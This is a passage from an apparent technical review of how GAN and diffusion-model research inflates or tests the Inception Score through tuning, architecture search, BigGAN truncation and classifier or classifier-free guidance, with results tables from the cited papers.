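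Published papers differed in how they computed the score. *Object-Centric Image Generation from Layouts* (2020) reports that papers in its subfield split the images into between three and five groups, and that using fewer groups raised the score of every method it compared. One earlier team replaced the Inception network with a different classifier.

### What changes as the score rises

Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2017), in *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets*, tracked the two parts of the score during training on CIFAR-10. They found that H(y), the entropy of the overall mix of labels, usually fell, although under the usual explanation it should rise as the generator learns to make more kinds of image. The IS still rises during training, so the whole gain must come from H(y|x), the uncertainty about single images, falling even faster. A likely reason is that the classifier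 spreads its labels for blurry early images over many ImageNet classes, then narrows them once recognisable animals and vehicles appear.

A team that picks a CIFAR-10 checkpoint by its IS may mostly be selecting for the classifier's confidence, which adversarial examples also raise. That confidence is an uneven guide even for real photographs. Zhou and colleagues measured an average label entropy of 2.14 for trucks and 3.80 for birds.

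They concluded instead that the IS mainly measures variety. In their simulation, the score fell as they removed classes at random. However, every simulated image had a completely certain label, so H(y|x) was always zero and only variety could change the score. The simulation shows that the IS responds to missing classes, but not that variety mainly determines the score in real training.

Zhou and colleagues also compared several GANs using other measures. Their AM Score uses a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 itself and falls when that classifier is more confident and when the mix of classes is closer to the mix in the real data. MS-SSIM compares the structure of pairs of images without a classifier. They averaged it within each class and reported the highest average, which shows whether a generator produces repetitive images within a class.

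| Model | IS | AM Score (lower is better) | Highest similarity within a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM-GAN | 8.83 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| LabelGAN | 8.63 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| AC-GAN*+ | 8.56 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| AC-GAN* | 7.41 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| AC-GAN*, classifier loss at one tenth | 7.19 | 0.23 | 0.35 |

The IS and AM Score rank models the same way when the differences are large. They rank LabelGAN and AC-GAN*+ differently, but those two are only 0.07 apart in IS, which is about one standard deviation of the IS across Progressive GAN seeds.

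The last two rows show a case where tuning by the score goes wrong. AC-GAN* trains its generator partly on the signal from a classifier, and at full strength this made the images within a class collapse towards each other. Cutting that part of the loss to a tenth stopped the collapse but lowered the IS from 7.41 to 7.19. A team that tuned this setting by either the IS or the AM Score would have kept the collapsed model.

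The gap of 0.22 is more than three times Progressive GAN's spread between seeds, so luck probably does not explain it, though Zhou and colleagues give only one result for each setting. The failure also differs from the one Barratt and Sharma predicted. The collapsed model could score well without making adversarial examples, because the IS does not penalise repetition within a class. Ordinary tuning can therefore do harm when one candidate has a fault that does not lower its score.

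BigGAN provides some counterevidence. Brock and colleagues chose its design on ImageNet, then trained it on a subset of JFT-300M, a much larger collection of photographs, and scored it with an Inception network trained on that collection. At equal width, their refinements lowered the FID from 48.38 to 23.48 and raised the IS from 23.27 to 24.78. Refinements that only suited the quirks of the ImageNet classifier would probably not have helped with new data and a retrained network. However, the IS rose by only 6%, compared with 13% on ImageNet.

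Progressive GAN looks worse by FID than by IS. *Dynamically Grown Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) lists Progressive GAN's record IS of 8.80 with an FID of 18.33, while the paper's own model has a lower IS of 8.64 but a much better FID of 12.10. The paper notes that well-performing GANs have similar Inception Scores even when their FIDs vary widely. At that level, picking the higher IS would often mean picking the worse FID, although FID is only a partial check.

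### How much tuning can explain

Lucic and colleagues tested whether tuning could account for the progress reported in GAN papers. They compared seven GANs with different loss functions, almost all using the same architecture, on four datasets: handwritten digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 and celebrity faces. Their main measure was FID, so the study is evidence about tuning by a score in general and only indirect evidence about the IS.

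*Are GANs Created Equal? A Large-Scale Study* trained each GAN on each dataset with 100 combinations of settings, drawn at random from wide ranges. It computed the FID every five epochs (passes through the training data) and kept the best value from each run to imitate early stopping. Training on CIFAR-10 lasted 100 epochs, which gave about 2,000 candidate checkpoints per GAN. The study then retrained the best combination 50 times with new seeds and reported the average, excluding outliers. Repeating the study would take nearly seven years on a single graphics processor.

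None of the seven GANs had the best FID on every dataset. WGAN-GP did best on faces, with an FID of 30.0 against 41.3 for the older WGAN, but worst on digits, with 20.3 against WGAN's 6.7. On CIFAR-10, WGAN scored 55.2 and WGAN-GP 55.8, followed by a GAN with one of the original 2014 loss functions at 58.5.

Lucic and colleagues also resampled their 100 runs to estimate the best FID that a team would find with a smaller budget. A weaker GAN with many tries could beat a stronger one with few, and on a small budget they could not distinguish the GANs statistically. They concluded that reported improvements may come more from computation and tuning than from new algorithms. A team that tunes its own method more than its rivals' can easily report an advance that is really due to the extra tuning. They also tested each GAN with only 50 combinations, drawn from narrower ranges that had worked on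 the clothing images. Some GANs did well with these ranges and others did not.

The results still show differences between the GANs. On faces, the gap between 30.0 and the 2014 loss function's 55.0 is many times the spread between seeds. Lucic and colleagues also cautioned that larger images and other architectures might show bigger differences. Good tuning has a lasting benefit, because a well-chosen learning rate keeps working with new seeds. The 50 retrainings separate this benefit from the part of a winner's lead that came from luck.

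They checked the classifier by recomputing the FID with VGG, another network trained on ImageNet, for models trained on faces. The rank correlation with the usual FID was 0.9, which suggests that their search did not mainly select for quirks of the Inception network. But the comparison covered FIDs up to 200, a range that includes very poor models. The two versions of the FID could correlate strongly across that range and still rank the best few models differently, and a search has to choose among those few.

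### Why choosing is weaker than following a gradient

The best of about two million equally good runs would score five standard deviations above the average, which on CIFAR-10 would add only 0.3 points to Progressive GAN's average. A lead of ten standard deviations would require nearly 10²³ runs and add 0.6 points. By contrast, Barratt and Sharma's gradient method raised the score of a GAN's images to about 900 with 100 steps on each image. The run counts assume that scores follow a bell curve, which is only a guess so far from the mean, but no plausible correction would close a gap this large.

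A few hundred checkpoints from a single run offer even less choice than a few hundred separate runs, because neighbouring checkpoints have almost the same weights. BigGAN generates images using a running average of the generator's weights over roughly the last 10,000 steps. The full version collapsed after about 165,000 steps on average, so a run yields only about 16 weight averages that do not largely overlap. Checking the score during such a run is mainly useful for finding out when the model has stopped improving.

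Selection also exploits only differences that already exist among the candidates. If all the candidates suit the classifier's quirks equally well, E has no variance and the winner gains nothing from it. If one candidate has a fault that raises its score, as the collapsed AC-GAN* did, choosing between two models is enough to select it. The limit is also weaker when each search starts from the previous winner, as some automated architecture searches do.

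### Choosing generators with fewer images

Scoring many generators on 50,000 images each takes a lot of computation. *A Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to Online Selection and Evaluation of Generative Models* (Hu, Leung and Farnia, 2025) reduces it by treating the choice of generator as a bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to find the best one without spending too many coins on the others. Here the machines are the generators, and spending a coin corresponds to generating a small batch of images.

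Always sampling from the generator with the highest score so far can go wrong early, because a good generator with an unlucky first batch may never be sampled again. Hu and colleagues' method, IS-UCB, instead ranks generators by the highest score each could plausibly have, based on its images so far. A generator with few images has a wide margin of error, so IS-UCB samples it more. If its high score was luck, the extra images bring the estimate down.

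To find this upper limit, the method computes a margin for the average probability of each class:

ε = √( (2V/n) · ln(4d/δ) ) + 7 ln(4d/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Here n is the number of images so far, V the variance of that class's probability across them, d the number of classes, and δ the accepted risk of error. The method moves each average by up to ε towards 1/e ≈ 0.37, where its contribution to the entropy is greatest, which gives the largest plausible H(y). A similar margin gives the smallest plausible H(y|x), and these two values give the upper limit on the score.

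Hu and colleagues proved that the total loss from sampling worse generators grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. In practice, though, the margins are very wide. With 5,000 images and a 5% risk of error, the second term of ε alone is about 0.005, while the average probability of each of 1,000 classes is 0.001. The experiments are therefore more informative than the guarantee. In each trial the method drew 5,000 images, in 1,000 batches of five, shared among all the generators. Over 20 trials it did clearly better than the obvious strategy on generators of CIFAR-10 images and of faces.

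IS-UCB corrects for the noise N but not for the classifier's error E. Hu and colleagues define the best generator as the one with the highest IS on 50,000 images, so even a perfect run of the method only finds the generator that scores highest under the Inception network. For the face generators, that score depends on how the network classifies the images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, none of which is a human face.

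## Searching for network architectures with the score as reward

Hu and colleagues' bandit method chooses among existing generators. Neural architecture search also designs the candidates, and many versions use the scores of earlier designs to decide what to try next.

An architecture search needs a space of allowed designs, a strategy for exploring it, and a way to rate each design. For an image classifier, the rating can be its accuracy on images it has not seen. In *AutoGAN*, Gong, Chang and colleagues (2019) noted that GANs have no equally obvious measure, and chose the Inception Score as the reward. The survey *Neural Architecture Search*, by White, Safari and colleagues (2023), lists the Inception Score and FID as the usual ratings in searches for GANs.

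Training every candidate design from scratch in order to score it takes a lot of compute. One early search for image classifiers took 3,150 GPU days, according to *EAGAN* (Ying, He and colleagues, 2021). Many later searches therefore use weight sharing. They train one large network that contains all the candidates, then score each candidate using weights from that network, without training it separately.

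### How AutoGAN works

AutoGAN builds its generator for CIFAR-10 from three blocks called cells. For each cell, the search chooses between two kinds of convolution block, three normalisation options (ways of rescaling the values inside the network, or none), three ways of enlarging the image, and whether to add a shortcut around the cell's layers. These choices give 36 options per cell. The search also selects which earlier cells feed directly into later ones, bringing the total to 36³ × 2³ = 373,248 possible generators.

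The controller that makes these choices is itself a small neural network. It produces one choice at a time, and each choice influences the next. It learns by a standard reinforcement learning rule, which in its basic form is

θ ← θ + η · (R − b) · ∇ ln P(a)

Here θ stands for the controller's weights, η for the step size, a for the sequence of choices, P(a) for its probability under the controller, R for the resulting generator's IS, and b for a running average of recent rewards. When a design scores above the average, its choices become more likely. The rule requires only one number per design, not the Inception network's gradient.

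The search ran for 90 rounds and took 43 hours. Each round trained the shared network for up to 15 epochs and then updated the controller 30 times, for a total of 2,700 updates. Every update scored a batch of designs, but Gong and colleagues do not state the batch size, so the total number of candidates is unknown. At the end, they sampled several designs from the controller, trained the highest-scoring ones from scratch, and kept the one with the best IS. They chose the IS over FID because the IS is faster to compute.

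The winning generator had an IS of 8.55 and an FID of 12.42. Its IS was still below the 8.80 of Progressive GAN, a hand-designed architecture.

Using the score as the search reward is the kind of optimisation Salimans and colleagues warned about in 2016, but the score has limited influence on the images. Choosing one design out of 373,248 takes about 18.5 bits, which is more than choosing among 100 checkpoints takes but far less than an attack on individual pixels uses. The generator's weights are still trained against a discriminator, without using the score.

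### Whether AutoGAN overfitted to its reward

The natural baseline is SN-GAN, a hand-designed GAN that AutoGAN's search space includes, with an IS of 8.22 and an FID of 21.7 on CIFAR-10. AutoGAN raised the IS by 4% and lowered the FID by 43%, although FID was not part of the reward. Gong and colleagues also ran two random searches of the same space, which reached an IS of 8.09 with an FID of 17.34 and an IS of 7.97 with an FID of 21.39. In these comparisons, the search that found a higher IS also found a better FID. When Gong and colleagues repeated AutoGAN's search with 1/FID as the reward, both scores changed over the search much as before.

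However, FID is a weak check on this search because it uses the same Inception network. An architecture that tended to produce textures that fool the network could improve both scores.

Gong and colleagues then tested whether the architecture had overfitted to CIFAR-10. They trained it with new weights on STL-10, a set of about 105,000 more varied photographs, which they reduced to 48 × 48 pixels. Its IS was 9.16, barely above SN-GAN's 9.10, while its FID was 31.01 against SN-GAN's 40.1. The architecture is clearly useful beyond the images used in the search. But the test still used the Inception network for scoring, so it cannot detect overfitting to that network. STL-10's images also come from ImageNet, on which the Inception network was trained.

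Tian, Su and colleagues (2020) later retrained the published AutoGAN architecture in *AlphaGAN*. The best of their three runs on CIFAR-10 had an IS of 8.38 and an FID of 13.95. This cut AutoGAN's lead over SN-GAN in IS by half, from 0.33 to 0.16, but its lead in FID by only a sixth. The difference is consistent with selection by luck, since picking the candidate with the highest IS inflates IS more than other measures. On STL-10, though, the retrained version beat the original on both scores (IS 9.38, FID 27.69), so differences between the two teams' training runs matter too.

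### Higher scores with worse FIDs

Two other searches give a less favourable picture. Wang and Huan (2019), in *AGAN*, searched for the generator and discriminator together and did not use weight sharing. With 200 GPUs running for six days, they trained about 20,000 designs for 5,000 steps each. Their reward was

R = (IS − 1) / (11.24 − IS)

where 11.24 is the IS of real CIFAR-10 photographs. The reward grows faster as the score approaches that value. Going from 7 to 8 adds 0.75, and going from 8 to 9 adds 1.41. Above 11.24 the reward turns negative, so the formula would have penalised the near-perfect scores of adversarial images, though no generator in the reported results came close.

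The table compares SN-GAN with the AGAN design that had the highest IS on each task:

| Task | IS, AGAN | IS, SN-GAN | FID, AGAN | FID, SN-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with class labels | 8.82 | 8.62 | 23.8 | 17.5 |
| CIFAR-10 without labels | 8.29 | 8.22 | 30.5 | 21.7 |
| STL-10 without labels | 9.23 | 9.10 | 52.7 | 40.1 |

In all three cases, AGAN has a slightly better IS and an FID that is 31% to 41% worse. The SN-GAN figures come from other papers, which may have used a different number of images for FID. Wang and Huan report an FID of 7.8 for real photographs, which in Chen's comparisons corresponds to sets of roughly 6,000 images. If that much sampling error affected only the AGAN figures, it could explain most of the gap on CIFAR-10. Even so, nothing suggests that selecting by IS for 1,200 GPU days improved the FID.

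Short training also made the reward unreliable. The design with the highest IS after 5,000 training steps appeared at step 913 of the search, but the designs that did best after full training came from its later stages.

The most direct comparison of rewards comes from Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Effective GAN Architecture Search*. Their method, E2GAN, uses AutoGAN's search space but adds one cell at a time, trains briefly, and rewards the improvement:

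reward for a new cell = rise in IS + 0.01 × fall in FID

They included FID because they had found that the two scores sometimes disagree and can bias the choice of architecture. To show this, they ran the search again with the FID term removed:

| Reward | IS, CIFAR-10 | FID, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| IS and FID | 8.51 | 11.26 |
| IS only | 8.81 | 15.64 |

The search that used only IS found a design with a higher IS, but its FID was 39% worse. In the same search space, Gong and colleagues had found that switching the reward from IS to FID made little difference.

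The FID term may not have caused the difference. Summed over all the cells, the combined reward equals the final IS minus 0.01 times the final FID, plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, the design from the IS-only search gets 8.65 and the design from the combined search gets 8.40. The IS-only search therefore found the better design even by the combined reward, at least after full training. FID may have mattered more during the search, when briefly trained generators have much higher FIDs and a gap of 50 points would change the reward by 0.5. The two searches may also have reached different designs by chance, since the comparison reports only one final design for each reward. Tian, Wang and colleagues concluded only that the scores can diverge "at least in certain edge cases".

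Chance seems to play a large part in which architecture a search selects. AutoGAN's architecture uses no normalisation and mostly enlarges images by copying neighbouring pixels, while E2GAN's uses batch normalisation and smooth interpolation. The two architectures' Inception Scores differ by only 0.04.

Even the IS-only design has a better FID than SN-GAN and both of AutoGAN's random searches. Another search could have found a design with a better FID, but the IS-only search did not produce the kind of breakdown that Barratt and Sharma predicted.

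### Searches that do not use the score

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *AdversarialNAS*, removed the IS from the search because computing it for every candidate takes too long. They did not discuss gaming the score. Their method starts with a network that blends all the possible operations at each point, each with an adjustable weight. Gradient descent tunes these weights so that the generator fools the discriminator better, while the discriminator's architecture adapts to avoid being fooled. At the end, the method keeps only the operation with the largest weight at each point. The search took one GPU day in a space of about 10³⁸ designs.

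AlphaGAN also uses gradients, but it rates a design by its duality gap, a measure of how far the generator and discriminator are from a stalemate. With Adv(G, D) as the loss that the discriminator D tries to raise and the generator G tries to lower, the gap is

V(G, D) = max over D′ of Adv(G, D′) − min over G′ of Adv(G′, D)

The first term is the loss after D has improved as much as possible against the current G, and the second is the loss after G has improved as much as possible against the current D. The gap is zero when neither network can gain by changing alone. In practice, Tian, Su and colleagues estimate it with a few training steps on images set aside from the training data. They rejected the IS and FID as search signals because both are slow to compute, depend on the task, and in their usual form cannot be optimised by gradient descent.

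The table shows results without class labels. EAGAN, the method of Ying and colleagues, evolves a population of designs and keeps each one unless another is at least as good on IS, FID and model size and better on at least one of them.

| Method | Search signal | IS, CIFAR-10 | FID, CIFAR-10 | IS, STL-10 | FID, STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGAN | IS | 8.29 | 30.5 | 9.23 | 52.7 |
| AutoGAN | IS | 8.55 | 12.42 | 9.16 | 31.01 |
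| E2GAN, second search | IS | 8.81 | 15.64 | – | – |
| E2GAN | IS and FID | 8.51 | 11.26 | 9.51 | 25.35 |
| EAGAN | IS, FID and size | 8.81 | 9.91 | 10.44 | 22.18 |
| AdversarialNAS | Discriminator's loss | 8.74 | 10.87 | 9.63 | 26.98 |
| AlphaGAN | Duality gap | 8.98 | 10.35 | 10.12 | 22.43 |

The searches that did not optimise the IS did no worse on it. AlphaGAN has the highest IS on CIFAR-10, and AdversarialNAS has a higher IS than two of the three searches that optimised the IS alone. Both also have better FIDs than those three searches.

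Part of the difference comes from the search spaces. Random search reached an IS of 8.46 in AlphaGAN's space, 8.09 in AutoGAN's and 6.74 in AdversarialNAS's. AlphaGAN scored 0.52 higher than random search in its own space, and AutoGAN scored 0.46 higher. E2GAN's IS-only search, which shares AutoGAN's space, scored 0.72 higher. Rewarding the IS may therefore help raise it a little, but the advantage is too small to suggest that these searches exploited the classifier. A likely reason is that the architecture gives little control over an image's fine texture, which depends mostly on the weights.

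AlphaGAN also depends partly on the score, though through a few decisions by people rather than thousands by a controller. Tian, Su and colleagues compared several versions of their search method by the IS and FID of the resulting generators and adopted the best configuration. The IS ranged from 7.06 to 8.98 across these versions. They then reported the best of three runs.

### No tests with an independent measure

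Alotaibi and Ahmed (2025), in *Neural Architecture Search for Generative Adversarial Networks*, warn that relying on the IS and FID risks "metric hacking", in which architectures look better than they are because the search tailored them to the scores. They recommend adding human evaluation and separate measures of realism and variety. They still rank the methods in their review by IS and FID, and take those scores as a sign that automated searches often find better architectures than human designers do.

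No study up to 2026 appears to have re-tested these architectures with an unrelated feature network or with human judges. Besides the two scores, the original papers report mainly sample images, which readers can inspect but which give no measured comparison. A re-test would take little computation compared with the searches. The code for AutoGAN, E2GAN, AdversarialNAS, AlphaGAN and EAGAN is public, as are AlphaGAN's trained models. Without such a test, AutoGAN's large improvement in FID is good evidence that its architecture suits the Inception network's features, but weaker evidence that people would prefer its images.

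## Tuning truncation and guidance when sampling

Architecture search chooses a network's design before its final training. Researchers can also raise the Inception Score after training, without changing the weights, by changing how they sample images. BigGAN has a setting for this called truncation, and diffusion models have one called guidance. Each is a single number, but changing it can move the score much more than choosing between trained networks.

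### Truncation in BigGAN

During training, BigGAN generates images from random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When sampling from the trained generator, Brock and colleagues redrew any number further from zero than a chosen threshold. This truncation restricts the inputs before any image is generated, unlike discarding finished images that score badly. Lowering the threshold makes individual images look better but also makes images within a class more alike.

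Brock and colleagues reported scores at four settings. These are the results at 128 pixels for BigGAN and for a deeper version, BigGAN-deep:

| Setting | IS, BigGAN | FID, BigGAN | IS, BigGAN-deep | FID, BigGAN-deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 98.8 | 8.7 | 124.5 | 5.7 |
| Listed as best FID | 126.5 | 7.7 | 148.1 | 6.3 |
| IS equal to that of real validation images | 166.3 | 9.6 | 166.5 | 7.4 |
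| Highest IS | 206 | 25 | 253 | 25 |

(For BigGAN-deep, the FID listed as the best is worse than the one without truncation. The paper does not explain this.)

The IS rises because it does not measure variety within a class. BigGAN receives a class label for every image, so an even mix of requested labels keeps H(y) close to its maximum of ln 1,000 whatever the threshold. The score is then roughly 1,000 · exp(−H(y|x)), which depends only on the classifier's confidence. By this formula, the rise from 124.5 to 253 means that the average label entropy fell from about 2.1 to 1.4. FID penalises lost variety, so for BigGAN it improves slightly at first as the threshold falls and then gets much worse.

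The best-known BigGAN result, an IS of 166.5 with an FID of 7.4, comes from the third row. Brock and colleagues chose the truncation threshold so that the IS would match the 166 of real photographs. Truncation accounts for more than a third of the improvement over the previous record of 52.5. The paper also reports the scores without truncation.

For BigGAN, truncation raised the IS by more than 30 times the standard deviation between training runs. Picking the best of 1,000 equally good runs would raise it by about three standard deviations. Choosing one of a few truncation thresholds uses very little information from the score, but the candidates differ greatly in the property that the score measures poorly.

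Truncation also influenced training. Some of the larger models produced saturated, damaged pictures when given truncated inputs. To prevent this, Brock and colleagues added a penalty on the generator's weights that makes it respond more smoothly to its inputs, and the share of models that worked with truncated inputs rose from 16% to 60%.

### Classifiers trained on truncated images

*Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models* (Ravuri and Vinyals, 2019) tested BigGAN-deep with a measure that does not use the Inception network. Ravuri and Vinyals replaced every image in the ImageNet training set with a generated image of the same class, trained a ResNet-50 classifier on the result, and measured its accuracy on real validation photographs. If the generator had captured what real images of each class look like, the classifier would do about as well as one trained on photographs.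 The test cost about $15 in computing time.

At 256 pixels, the first guess of a classifier trained on photographs was right 73.1% of the time, compared with 42.7% for one trained on BigGAN-deep's images, a relative loss of 41.6%. The right class was among the top five guesses 91.5% of the time for the first classifier and 65.9% for the second, a relative loss of 27.9%. The paper's abstract swaps the two losses. The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images had zero accuracy on four classes, including balloons and spatulas.

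Those figures come from the best truncation setting. Ravuri and Vinyals tried eight in all, where a parameter of τ means redrawing values outside the range from −2τ to 2τ:

| Training images | IS | FID | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep, τ = 2.0 | 49.5 | 28.7 | 41.0% |
| BigGAN-deep, τ = 1.5 | 109.4 | 11.8 | 42.7% |
| BigGAN-deep, τ = 1.0 | 214.6 | 7.4 | 39.1% |
| BigGAN-deep, τ = 0.8 | 258.7 | 9.2 | 32.9% |
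| BigGAN-deep, τ = 0.5 | 316.3 | 14.4 | 15.7% |
| BigGAN-deep, τ = 0.2 | 339.1 | 20.8 | 5.1% |
| Near-copies of photographs | 203.9 | 8.7 | 69.9% |
| Photographs | 331.8 | 2.5 | 73.1% |

All three measures improve as τ falls from 2.0 to 1.5. The IS and FID still improve from 1.5 to 1.0, but accuracy starts to fall. Only the IS improves below 1.0. The correlation between IS and accuracy over the eight settings is −0.86. Choosing τ by FID would lower accuracy by about 3.6 percentage points compared with the best setting, while choosing it by IS would lower accuracy by nearly 38.

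This is a clear case of a held-out measure getting worse while the IS keeps rising, though the images are not adversarial examples. When Ravuri and Vinyals added generated images to the real training set instead of replacing it, some of the most heavily truncated images raised top-five accuracy by about 0.2 points. Images from the other generator they tried, VQ-VAE-2, lowered it. The truncated images are therefore recognisable examples of their classes, but too alike to train a classifier well on their own.

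The near-copies in the table are ImageNet photographs that VQ-VAE-2 compressed and reconstructed. They look almost identical to the originals and are nearly as useful for training, but BigGAN-deep at τ = 1.0 beats them on both IS and FID. VQ-VAE-2's newly generated images had an IS of 43.4 and an FID of 38.1, both poor scores, yet training on them gave 54.8% accuracy, well above BigGAN-deep's best.

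Classification accuracy also misses some failures. A generator that memorised its training set would get a perfect result. In principle, a generator that mixed real-looking images with noise would too, provided the classifier could tell the two apart. The measure shows whether images cover their classes well enough to be useful, which is only part of what people mean by quality.

### Classifier guidance

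Truncation does not carry over directly to diffusion models. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) notes that reducing the random noise during sampling only makes the images blurry. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) found a substitute that uses a classifier to steer each denoising step.

At each step, the diffusion model has a partly noisy image z and a requested class c. Its network estimates the noise, ε(z, c), and this estimate also indicates how to change z to make it more probable as an image of that class:

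ε(z, c) ≈ −σ · ∇ log p(z|c)

where σ is the current noise level. Classifier guidance adds the gradient of a separate classifier, trained on noisy images, with a strength w:

ε̃ = ε(z, c) − w · σ · ∇ log p(c|z)

The finished images then come approximately from the distribution

p̃(x|c) ∝ p(x|c) · p(c|x)^w

Suppose the model produces two images of a dog equally often without guidance, and the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 90% for the first and 50% for the second. The first becomes 1.8 times as common as the second with w = 1, and 1.8⁴ ≈ 10.5 times as common with w = 4.

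Guidance raises the IS by design because it favours images that one ImageNet classifier labels confidently, and the IS is higher when another ImageNet classifier labels images confidently.

In Barratt and Sharma's one-dimensional example, optimising the score directly leads to a generator that outputs infinite values. Guidance keeps samples closer to the real data because the factor p(x|c) makes distant points improbable. Applying guidance with w = 4 to the right-hand class moves its mean only from 1 to about 2.1, reduces its variance from 2 to about 1.1, and raises the classifier's confidence at the mean from 73% to 89%. The resulting class is narrower than the real one and off-centre.

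Real networks may behave less well than this example. The guiding classifier has its own flaws, and each denoising step follows its gradient, much as Barratt and Sharma's loop followed the gradient of the Inception network. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks, so images that exploit the guiding classifier could also fool the Inception network. Ho and Salimans asked whether guidance improves the IS and FID "simply because it is adversarial against such classifiers".

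### Guidance without a classifier

To find out, they removed the classifier. During training, they hid the class label from the diffusion model in a random 10%, 20% or 50% of cases, so that one network learned to estimate the noise both with the label, ε(z, c), and without it, ε(z). During sampling, they combined the two estimates:

ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε(z, c) − w · ε(z)

The formula exaggerates the difference the label makes. Setting w = 0 gives the ordinary model, and larger values push the image further towards features typical of its class and away from those common to all images.

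Ho and Salimans generated 50,000 ImageNet images at each strength. The table gives a selection of their results, with a hidden-label rate of 10% at 64 pixels and 256 denoising steps at 128 pixels:

| w | IS, 64 pixels | FID, 64 pixels | IS, 128 pixels | FID, 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.7 | 1.80 | 82.5 | 7.27 |
| 0.1 | 66.1 | 1.55 | 106.1 | 4.53 |
| 0.3 | 92.8 | 3.03 | 158.5 | 2.43 |
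| 0.5 | 119.3 | 5.74 | 208.0 | 2.98 |
| 1.0 | 170.1 | 12.60 | 298.0 | 7.86 |
| 2.0 | 225.5 | 21.03 | 377.4 | 15.93 |
| 4.0 | 260.2 | 26.22 | 421.0 | 21.53 |

The IS rises throughout, passing the 166 of real validation photographs at 128 pixels soon after w = 0.3. FID improves with a little guidance and then gets worse. (The paper's text describes FID as decreasing between the two optima, but its tables show it increasing.)

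These gains are as large as those from a classifier. At 128 pixels, classifier-free guidance reached an FID of 2.43, compared with 2.97 for Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier-guided model, which has the same architecture. However, classifier-free guidance runs the diffusion network twice per step. With half as many steps, which makes the computation similar, its best FID was 3.02.

Ho and Salimans concluded that guidance can raise both scores without attacking a classifier. Part of their argument is mathematical. By Bayes' rule, a model with exact probabilities would contain an implicit classifier, p(c|z) ∝ p(z|c)/p(z), and the difference between its two noise estimates would be that classifier's gradient up to scaling. A trained network's estimates are inexact and in general are not the gradient of any function, so they argue that the steps cannot be a gradient attack on a classifier. However,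 a step can push an image in an adversarial direction without being an exact gradient. A better reason to accept their conclusion is that the implicit classifier comes from a network trained only to remove noise, not to separate classes, so there is less reason to expect it to share an ordinary classifier's weaknesses.

The test shows that the gain does not require a classifier's gradients. How much of the gain from ordinary classifier guidance was adversarial is still unknown, because it can't be inferred from a different method's similar scores. Finding out would require having people or an unrelated network rate images from both methods.

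A higher IS can just mean less varied output, even without any adversarial effect. Ho and Salimans describe the loss of variety as the expected effect of guidance, and warn that it could be harmful where a model already represents some kinds of data poorly. They also noticed that strongly guided images have saturated colours, and the IS can rise despite this visible fault. FID is also ambiguous. At 128 pixels, it is about the same at w = 0 and w = 1, although the IS is 3.6 times as high at w = 1 and the two sets of images have opposite faults.

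### Replacing the guiding classifier with a robust one

In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, Kawar, Ganz and Elad kept classifier guidance but used adversarial training to make the classifier harder to fool. If it worked mainly by exploiting the classifier's weaknesses, this change should have reduced the benefit of guidance.

It didn't. On CIFAR-10, the robust classifier gave a better FID than the ordinary one at every strength above zero:

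| Guidance strength | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID, ordinary classifier | 7.67 | 7.65 | 7.62 | 7.65 | 7.87 |
| FID, robust classifier | 7.67 | 7.62 | 7.58 | 7.60 | 7.79 |

The differences are only 0.03 to 0.08, and selection explains part of them. Kawar and colleagues trained robust classifiers with 15 settings and kept the one with the best FID at a strength of 0.25. The 15 averaged 7.63, against 7.65 for the single ordinary classifier, so choosing the best one raised the advantage from 0.02 to 0.05. Twelve of the 15 beat the ordinary classifier, which suggests that the advantage is real but very small.

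Guidance matters more on ImageNet. Without it, the diffusion model's FID at 128 pixels was 5.91. Guidance with the ordinary classifier lowered it to 2.97, and guidance with the robust one lowered it to 2.85.

Kawar and colleagues also showed people 200 pairs of generated ImageNet images and asked which image in each pair was more realistic and closer to the description. The two images in a pair shared a class label and random seed, but one was made with the robust classifier and the other with the ordinary one. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier, 32.4% favoured the ordinary one and the rest had no preference. These answers are a true held-out measure, and they favour the robust classifier, as FID does.

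However, the survey compared the classifiers at different strengths, 1 for the robust classifier and 0.5 for the ordinary one, which were the best settings each team had found. Precision is the share of generated images whose features fall within the region that real images occupy, and recall is the share of real images whose features fall within the region that generated images occupy. At the strengths in the survey, the robust classifier had higher precision (0.82 against 0.78) but lower recall (0.56 against 0.59). This matters because people who see one image from each method can notice better precision but not lost variety. When both classifiers ran at a strength of 1, the robust one had higher precision (0.82 against 0.80) and higher recall (0.56 against 0.53).

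Kawar and colleagues argue that an ordinary classifier's gradients are unreliable in principle, because adding the same arbitrary function of the image to all its class scores would not change its predictions. This objection applies to gradients of the raw scores, but guidance uses the gradient of the log-probability, where the added function cancels out. They also argue that a robust classifier's gradients cannot be adversarial to the metrics, because people can see the features that the gradients pick out. Santurkar and colleagues' robust-classifier images cast doubt on this, because they had recognisable content and still got an inflated IS.

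Guiding denoising with a classifier's gradient does not reliably produce images that even that classifier assigns to the requested class. *GradCheck* (Vaeth, Fruehwald et al., 2024) tested this on a small diffusion model that draws four kinds of sports ball. When the classifier had been trained only on clean images, its gradients pointed in almost unrelated directions from one step to the next, and it recognised the requested ball in only 15.6% of the finished images, below the 25% expected by chance. A classifier trained on noisy images recognised it in 96.9%. Vaeth and colleagues tuned the guidance strength for the noise-trained classifier, and the dataset is very simple, but the result suggests that steering a diffusion model is harder than altering the pixels of a finished picture.

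Together with Ho and Salimans's test, these experiments make it unlikely that guidance improves the IS and FID mainly through adversarial examples. There is much stronger evidence that guidance reduces variety. With the ordinary ImageNet classifier, raising the guidance strength from 0 to 4 increased precision from 0.70 to 0.86 and cut recall from 0.65 to 0.37. The pattern was the same with the robust classifier.

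### How researchers choose the guidance strength

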